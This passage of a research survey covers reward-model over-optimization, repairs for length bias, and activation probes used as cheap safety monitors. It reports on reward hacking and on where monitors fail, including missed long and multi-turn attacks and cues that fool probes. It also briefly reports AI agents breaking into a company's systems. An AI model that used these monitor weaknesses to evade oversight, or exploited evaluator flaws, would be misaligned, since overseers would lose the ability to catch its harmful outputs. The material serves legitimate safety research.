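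Prediction-powered inference is a more general method. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it as taking the judge's average score on a large unlabeled set and subtracting the average difference between judge and human scores on a small labeled set. If the judge accepts 60% of 10,000 unlabeled answers, and accepts 62% of 200 labeled answers while people accept 51% of them, the estimate is 49%. A refinement adjusts how much weight the judge's predictions get. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier results determine which models people compare next.

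The labels may still be better used to estimate the average directly. Lee and colleagues compared their formula with a human-only estimate from the same number of labels. When a judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, the formula can be more precise only if the judge is right at least 85% of the time, even with unlimited unlabeled data. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval. On Chatbot Arena, the correction brought the average bias in six models' win rates close to zero, but the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

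Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average error is the same in the labeled and unlabeled sets. Lee and colleagues' formula assumes only that the judge's two error rates stay the same, so the share of correct answers can change. Length bias can break both assumptions. A judge that favors long answers will accept more wrong answers from a wordy model than from a terse one, so error rates measured on one model's answers may give the wrong correction for another's.

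## Repaired evaluators used to select and train responses

Most of the tests so far used a fixed set of responses, but in use the evaluator's scores affect which responses are kept or produced. Best-of-N sampling keeps the highest-scoring response, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of response more common. A response can score high because it is good or because it triggers an error that the repair missed, so both procedures can select for these errors as well as for quality. Even if an error is so rare that it barely changes accuracy on fixed pairs, the responses that trigger it can make up most of the highest-scoring ones.

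### How a search finds rare errors

Suppose a repaired reward model scores 199 out of 200 responses at their true quality, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 1 in 200 has a flaw that makes the model score it above all unflawed responses, although flawed responses are only of average quality. On random pairs, this model picks the better response about 99.5% of the time. Best-of-N sampling selects a flawed response whenever the N candidates include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.995^N.

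| N | Winners with the flaw | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.00 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 1.01 |
| 16 | 7.7% | 1.63 |
| 64 | 27.4% | 1.70 |
| 256 | 72.3% | 0.78 |
| 1,024 | 99.4% | 0.02 |

More candidates help at first, and the response selected from 16 is much better than a random one. Beyond about 64, the evaluator's flaw influences the selection more than response quality does. At 1,024, the selected response is no better than a random one, even though its score is higher than with fewer candidates.

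Reinforcement learning can amplify a flaw in a similar way. Developers usually penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal trained model gives each response a probability proportional to

(starting probability) · e^(score/β)

A flaw that adds b points to a response's score therefore multiplies the odds of that flaw appearing by e^(b/β). With b = 2 and β = 0.25, a flaw that starts in one in 200 responses ends up in 94%. A repair that cuts the bonus to 0.5 points reduces this to 3.6%, so even a partial repair helps a lot. But halving β to 0.125 raises the share to 22%.

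### Earlier work on over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimized a language model against the smaller ones and tracked the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized model has moved from its starting point, the gold score followed these curves:

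best-of-N: d(a − c·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − c·log d)

The constants a and c depend on the reward model. In both cases the gold score rises and then falls, while the smaller model's own score keeps rising. Larger reward models and more training data generally slowed the decline.

Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the models shared some errors. Combining models from different pretraining runs worked better than combining models that differed only in their fine-tuning. Several heads on one frozen network have even more in common, so averaging them is unlikely to protect much against reward hacking. Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that training with reward models of similar accuracy can produce models of quite different quality.

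### Best-of-64 after removing length

Fein and colleagues tested whether projecting out a length direction helps reward models select better responses. They had a small Llama model write 64 responses to each of 293 prompts from AlpacaEval, and computed a new direction from the two longest and two shortest responses to each prompt. They then used the edited reward models to choose among 64 candidates for each of 512 other prompts.

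Best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, so the relevant measure is the correlation between length and score within each prompt. The average magnitude of this correlation across the five reward models fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In comparisons adjusted for length, the edited model's choices beat the original's between 51.5% and 54.4% of the time for four reward models, but only 46.2% of the time for the AllenAI model.

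The fitted length curve from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* reduced the correlation between reward and length, pooled across prompts, from 0.32 to 0.04. But the average correlation within prompts was 0.12, slightly higher than with no correction. A method can therefore appear to remove length bias without removing it from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, which are the ones used for selection.

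The researchers also tested selection on GSM8K, where they could check the answers. They fitted new directions on 512 questions, then used the reward models to choose among 64 solutions to each of 807 other questions.

| Reward model | Accuracy of selected solutions, original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 32.8% | 36.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 65.8% | 65.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 71.9% | 71.9% |
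| Skywork-Llama 8B | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Mean | 62.1% | 62.8% |

The average gain comes entirely from DeBERTa, the older model with a strong preference for long answers. Results on fixed pairs would have predicted otherwise, since the length edit raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on long correct answers by 19 points there and lowered DeBERTa's by 37. The results probably differ because the fixed pairs contained solutions deliberately expanded to almost three times their length. Among the 64 ordinary solutions, the four newer models' scores barely correlated with length even before the edit, so there was little to repair.

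### Selection and training with BiasReducer

Liu and colleagues' BiasReducer study used an edited head for both selection and training. They edited RM-Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and had it choose among two small language models' responses to Chatbot Arena prompts. The original and edited heads scored the same candidates. The prompts used to choose the edits were separate from the test prompts, which removes an advantage that BiasReducer had on the fixed benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the selected responses from 1 to 10 and marked those that were needlessly long. In each cell below, the first figure is for the original head and the second is for the head with up to four edits.

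| Model writing the responses | N | Needlessly long | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 65%, 55% | 4.84, 4.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 64%, 55% | 4.82, 4.85 |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 65%, 59% | 4.96, 4.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 70%, 57% | 4.16, 4.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 72%, 57% | 4.54, 4.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 256 | 74%, 62% | 4.43, 4.49 |

The edit reduced the share of needlessly long responses in every case, by 6 to 15 points. Quality improved by an average of 0.18 points at N = 16 but by less than 0.05 at the larger values. With the edited head, the share of needlessly long responses was 4 or 5 points higher at N = 256 than at N = 16. Both changes would be expected if some of the bias survived the edit and a wider search exposed more of it, but they are small enough to be noise.

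For training, Liu and colleagues used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and learns from how each response's score compares with the group average. The two runs for each language model differed only in the reward head.

| Model | Trained with | Quality | Needlessly long | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
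| Qwen3-4B | Original head | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited head | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original head | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited head | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The original head made Qwen's responses much wordier and hardly any better. The edited head prevented most of the added length and produced better responses than the original. Llama's responses were equally good with either head. This is the best evidence so far that editing an evaluator's final weights can improve what a trained model writes.

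The evidence is thin. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so the sycophancy results are 8 responses against 4 for Qwen and 11 against 3 for Llama. The reward model is also a favorable choice, because the edits raised its accuracy on the benchmark built from Arena votes by 36 points, twice the average for the five reward models. Lamparth found that penalizing length can make a model overconfident instead. Claude also checked the responses for unsupported confidence, but the paper doesn't report the results, so we can't tell whether that happened here.

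### Training on a probe's labels

An evaluator can also label data for training. Mukherjee and Sitaram labeled the same response pairs using a judge's verdicts, a probe on that judge's activations, and human choices. They trained small language models on each set of labels using direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. The table shows how often the trained models agreed with human labels on new pairs.

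| Pairs, judge size and trained model size | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, 7B judge, 1.5B model | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| LLMBar, 7B judge, 3B model | 62.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| RewardBench 2, 7B judge, 1.5B model | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| RewardBench 2, 9B judge, 1.5B model | 94.0% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench 2, 7B judge, 3B model | 92.3% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

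In the first row, the probe's labels recovered about 90% of the difference between verdict labels and human labels. That test had only 80 pairs, so the accuracies for verdict, probe and human labels correspond to 37, 63 and 66 correct choices. For the larger model in the second row, the probe's labels recovered 63% of the difference. On RewardBench 2, they added only 1 to 2.5 points.

Length may again explain the LLMBar results. On the adversarial pairs, always picking the shorter response scores 79.9%, about the same as the models trained on probe labels. Those models may have learned that rule from the probe. The test measures only choices between existing responses, so it doesn't show whether the trained models write better ones.

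### When a better score doesn't mean better selection

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared how accurate reward models were on benchmarks with how useful they were for selecting responses. They trained linear heads on frozen Qwen3-VL models, which take images and text. Each head learned to score a human-written image caption above an altered copy, such as one that changed a red fence to blue. They used human preference labels only to choose which layer to read.

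The heads did well on benchmarks. On VL-RewardBench, which contains pairs of responses about images, the head on the 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.4%, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. The best layer for the head was always 4 to 12 layers below the top. On the 4-billion-parameter model, it beat the last layer by 5.8 points on the main categories of another benchmark.

The researchers then used heads on the smaller models to choose among 16 candidates, with mixed results:

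- When choosing captions, the heads trained on altered captions did no better than the model's single most likely output, although the candidates included captions with far fewer errors.
- On two sets of questions about images, taking the most common answer among the candidates beat the heads by 1.4 to 3.8 points.
- On harder questions, where the most common answer was often wrong, the head on the 2-billion-parameter model beat majority voting by 10.8 points and the head on the 8-billion-parameter model beat it by 7.2. The smaller model's head had the lower score on VL-RewardBench. An untrained method, which picks the answer the model finds most probable, gained 9.2 points.

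Two heads with nearly the same overall accuracy can also learn different things. The researchers trained one head on caption changes that CLIP, a model that matches images to text, could easily detect, and a second head on changes that CLIP mostly missed. On a general benchmark, the first head scored 60.3% and the second 59.7%. The first did better on pairs that test for invented image content (78.4% to 72.0%), and the second did better on reasoning pairs (63.4% to 56.8%). Both heads use the same frozen features, so the difference comes from their training data.

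Li and colleagues then trained a head on the kind of comparison that selection requires. They used automatic checks to mark the model's own candidates right or wrong, and formed 3,462 pairs, each with one right and one wrong response to the same prompt. Using this head to choose captions, rather than taking the model's single most likely caption, reduced the share of captions that mention an absent object by 5.1 points. But the head's accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, below the 66.9% and 68.2% of the heads trained on altered captions.

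The same approach worked for choosing generated images. A head trained on checked images raised the share that passed an automatic test by 5.4 points over random choice (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 10.3). A head trained on altered captions lowered it by 6.5 points.

These results extend the last-layer retraining finding that a head is only as good as the data used to fit it. For selection, the most useful data are the mistakes of the model whose responses the head will judge. But the caption result has a weakness, because the same automatic check supplied the training labels and measured the improvement. The head could have reduced the error count by choosing captions that mention fewer objects.

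### A reward model that reads the policy's activations

The model in training, called the policy, changes over time, so data collected at the start become outdated. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, address this with R2M, a reward model that also reads the policy's activations. (This Huang is not the one behind *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*.) The reward model's underlying language model stays frozen. A small attention module uses its last-token vector h to pick out information from the policy's last-layer activations for the whole response, and produces a second vector ĥ. The scoring head then reads a mixture of the two:

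(1 − ω)ĥ + ωh

The weight ω starts near 1 and decreases during training, so the policy's activations gradually count for more. After each policy update, the researchers pair the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and train the attention module and head on these new preference pairs. An extra loss term widens the gaps between scores within each group of responses.

The table shows results with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO. The dialogue columns give length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last column gives win rates for summaries of Reddit posts.

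| Reward model | Dialogue, Qwen2.5-3B | Dialogue, Llama-3-8B | Summaries, Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 21.9% | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Head updated during training | 23.2% | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M without its own training | 15.8% | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 24.8% | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Updating only the head helped slightly on dialogue but hurt considerably on summaries. Its training pairs came from the reward model's own scores, so they contained no new information about what people prefer. If the reward model favors long answers, this kind of update can reinforce that bias. The result therefore isn't evidence against refitting a head with fresh human labels.

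R2M learns from its own rankings too, but it also takes the policy's activations as input. When Huang and colleagues replaced those activations with random noise, the win rate for Llama fell to 25.4%, below that of the frozen reward model. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with preference labels from GPT-4, accuracy rose from 72.3% for the original reward model to 77.4% and 78.6% for R2M after training with the two dialogue models. These results suggest that some of the missing information was not in the reward model's representation, so no new head on h could have recovered it.

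Reading the policy's activations also carries the risk that training could shift them in ways that raise the score without improving the text. The higher win rates suggest that this wasn't a serious problem in these runs, but longer training would be a harder test.

### What nobody has tested yet

Liu and colleagues trained with BiasReducer for 80 rounds and report results only from the end. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, quality rose and then fell as optimization continued, so a single measurement can't show whether quality was still improving or had already peaked. A better test would track quality throughout a much longer run and use human raters, since an AI judge may share some of the reward model's biases.

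The evidence for HARVE comes from fixed pairs of answers, so its effect on selection and training is unknown. Its edits may also behave differently under optimization, because they penalize what the old head rewarded rather than ignoring it. If the original head rewarded answers for dropping caveats, the edited one rewards adding them, and training could produce answers with far too many. Fixed pairs in which the more cautious answer is always better can't reveal this problem.

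None of these studies used fresh human labels on the policy's latest responses to refit a text reward model's head repeatedly during training. Li and colleagues did one round with automatic labels on image tasks, and R2M updates continually but learns from its own scores. Refitting a linear head takes so little compute that it could be repeated many times, so the main expense would be the human labels.

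## Cheap heads for monitoring large models

Small heads are also attractive for oversight because they need little compute. A developer that offers a large model to the public may want to check every conversation for dangerous requests or deception. Doing this with a second model of the same size would roughly double the compute needed, while a probe on the first model's activations adds almost none. Such a probe reads the activations of the monitored model rather than those of a separate evaluator, and it usually classifies single conversations instead of ranking two responses. Like a new reward head, it can only use information that the frozen activations contain.

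### What the probe adds to the bill

A model already computes its activations to answer the user. Llama-3.3-70B produces 8,192 of them per token at each layer, so a linear probe adds one product of two 8,192-entry vectors per token. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate that running the same model as a separate monitor takes about 140 billion arithmetic operations per token. Their main probe takes 16,384, about 8.5 million times fewer. These figures exclude training. The reduction is smaller for probes that predict an AI judge's errors, which Radharapu and colleagues estimate take about a tenth of the computation needed to sample ten verdicts.

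McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a model's output could lead to serious harm, as with medical or investment advice. Their probe reads a layer a little before the middle of the network. For each token t with activations a_t, it computes how high-stakes the token looks, θ_v·a_t, and how much weight the token should get:

score = Σ_t α_t(θ_v·a_t), where α_t = e^(θ_q·a_t) / Σ_s e^(θ_q·a_s)

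The researchers trained the two vectors θ_v and θ_q on about 8,000 synthetic texts from GPT-4o, after filtering out those in which single words revealed the answer. On six other datasets, the probe's average AUROC was 0.916, compared with 0.929 for Llama-3.3-70B prompted to do the same task. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 0.887 and the prompted model 0.877. GPT-4o also labeled the test data, so the scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, although people who checked its labels mostly agreed with them.

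The gap was wider when false alarms had to be rare. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best prompted model caught 55%.

### Two-stage monitoring

Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are high-stakes. The probe would catch 430 of them and also flag 9,990 others. Only about 4% of its flags would be right, far too few to justify blocking users. But a stronger evaluator could check every flagged conversation by reading about 1% of the traffic.

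Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a report from Anthropic, write the cost of such a system as

total cost = c₁ + f·c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless inputs that the first stage passes on. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the stronger evaluator and passes on 5% of harmless inputs, the system costs 5.1% as much as running the stronger evaluator on everything.

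In this design, the stronger evaluator sees only what the probe flags, so the system can't catch more than the probe does. A developer who wants to catch more than 43% has to lower the probe's threshold. McKenzie and colleagues suggest accepting false alarms on 20% to 40% of harmless conversations at the first stage, but the second stage then uses 20% to 40% as much compute as full monitoring. In their tests, they sent the conversations with probe scores closest to the median to a second monitor and averaged the two monitors' scores. This typically matched a stronger monitor's accuracy with a third to half of its compute, but never beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter model.

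Cunningham and colleagues got larger savings on a narrower task, detecting requests for information about biological weapons. They trained probes on the activations of the largest model in a Claude 3 Sonnet family, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts. For comparison, they fully trained separate classifiers based on smaller models, which cost 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much to run as the largest model. Their better linear probes performed between the 2% and 9% classifiers. With the largest model as the second stage, the best first stages cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy.

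They also retrained only the final layer of the large model, which roughly matched the 25% classifier. This layer is a full block of the network, with far more parameters than a linear head. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear gain over this, and training the whole model was only slightly better. So for this task, the activations entering the final layer already held nearly all the information the classifier needed.

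Anthropic has since put a two-stage system into production. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to compute, compared with 23.7% for the first version, which used separate classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the new system, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. Linear probes are only one of several changes behind these figures, so the reduction in added compute doesn't measure what probes achieve alone.

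### Long inputs

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens works badly on long inputs. If 10 tokens in a 10,000-token prompt each score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.001. Cunningham and colleagues instead computed a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token, and took its highest value. After five tokens in a row with a score of 1, this value reaches 0.97, however long the prompt is. The plain average did worse than even their smallest classifier.

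In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on much longer prompts. They trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The long test prompts contained a lot of code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The weighted error in the last column counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and includes some kinds of input not shown here.

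| Monitor | Ordinary long inputs flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, running average | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, short windows | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
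| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |

The running average caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged 13.6% of ordinary long inputs, because taking the maximum over hundreds of thousands of tokens gives a harmless prompt many chances to score high. An ordinary attention probe has the opposite problem because it spreads its weights over too many tokens. The researchers instead computed the attention-weighted average within windows of ten tokens and took the highest result.

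All these probes read activations from the same frozen model, so the misses on long attacks came mostly from the readout. A better readout fixed them without any long training examples. Training an ordinary attention probe on long inputs also worked but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The windowed probe matched Flash on short attacks and beat it on long ones, but missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks. The paper's claim that a variant of this probe outperforms every language model tested conflicts with the variant's weighted error of 2.50%, which was higher than that of Flash or Pro. Combining a probe with Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap. Google has deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

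### How many labels, and from whom

A monitor needs examples that someone has labeled correctly. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how many, using 20 models and up to a million labels per task. One task was to tell true statements from false ones, such as whether a certain person served in the US Army or the Marine Corps. The two statements in each pair differed only in the answer, which kept other wording from becoming a misleading cue. For probes that read every layer and token, the error (1 − AUROC) roughly followed

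E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B/(B + D√N)

Here N is the model's size in billions of parameters, D is the number of labels, and E(N) is the lowest error the probe can reach on a model of that size. For the Qwen2.5 models, E(N) was 0.15·N^(−0.22) and B was 3,400. The formula gives these AUROC values:

| Labels | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
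| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The formula was off by about 0.03 on average and by 0.115 at worst. Probes on larger models need fewer labels and can reach a lower final error. Beyond about 100,000 labels, more labeling hardly helps, and only a different probe or a better representation can reduce the error further. Some of the remaining error may come from facts the model doesn't know.

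Wu and Wei could take their labels from a database of facts. Oversight is hardest where no such database exists and people can't judge the answers themselves. On one task where models far outperform people, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) found that human labels were only 60% accurate. If the mistakes were random, the earlier formula for labeling noise implies that a probe would need 25 times as many labels as with perfect ones, but more labels won't correct mistakes that most people share.

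### From easy cases to hard ones

One way around this is to train the probe on easy cases, where people can supply reliable labels, and hope that it also works on hard ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on models they had trained to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name Bob, such as accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high. The models answered correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice.

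The researchers trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. To succeed on Bob's questions, a probe had to find the model's representation of the right answer instead of learning to predict the model's output. The best method reached an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's wrong labels scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, so the method recovered about three quarters of the difference. The share ranged across datasets from 92% for the sentiment of reviews to 40% for science questions.

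Probes on middle layers tended to follow the right answer, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output, so a new head on the last layer could repeat the errors it is supposed to catch. These models were also favorable cases, because light LoRA training had taught them when to give a wrong answer and left most of their original knowledge in place.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between much less similar tasks. They trained a probe only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. Its AUROC was 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 on the 8B version. The 70B result is impressive, given how little the two tasks have in common.

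Misleading cues were harder to handle. The researchers took pairs of right and wrong solutions to math problems and added a note to a randomly chosen solution in each pair, saying that a character agreed with it. Most of the methods they tried, including some that use no labels, lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of verb tense by less than 2. On political statements, nearly all the methods followed the speaker's political leaning more closely than the truth, even when the prompt was about truth.

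The methods were also about as confident on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on math solutions. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed in practice, because measuring accuracy on the hard cases requires the labels that are missing.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) trained whole language models on questions of one difficulty and tested them on others. Across six benchmarks, performance carried over less well as the gap in difficulty grew. A probe may behave differently because it leaves the model's knowledge unchanged, but the result is a reason to test the probe at intermediate difficulty before relying on it for the hardest cases.

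### Conditions for using a probe

Developers have access to their own models' activations, but outside auditors often don't, and companies resist granting it because of trade secrets and privacy. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much access a lie detector needs, using four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output was crucial, but deeper access added little. For kinds of lies absent from the training data, more access didn't always help. Even basic access can be hard to get. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigators couldn't query the main model involved.

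A probe may need refitting after each model update, because its weights apply to one model's activations and an update can change what those activations mean. Wu and Wei write that each new model needs a new probe and new labels. However, labels that describe only the text, such as whether a request is harmful, should be reusable if the developer runs the same text through the new model. Labels for whether the old model was lying can't be reused, because the new model may behave differently. To help developers plan, Wu and Wei fitted their formulas to the smaller models in a family and predicted the probe's error on the next larger one. The prediction was within 0.02 of the true value in 72% of cases.

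Probes need to be tested on the kinds of input they will receive, because a good average score can hide a serious weakness. McKenzie and colleagues' probe did worse than almost every other monitor on mental-health posts, and they don't know why. It also flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not the same message without the word "emergency". Further training on as few as 32 labeled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it, and with more examples it outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. Developers who also train the monitored model against the probe's score need to repeat these tests during training, since optimization can exploit the probe's errors as it does those of a reward model.
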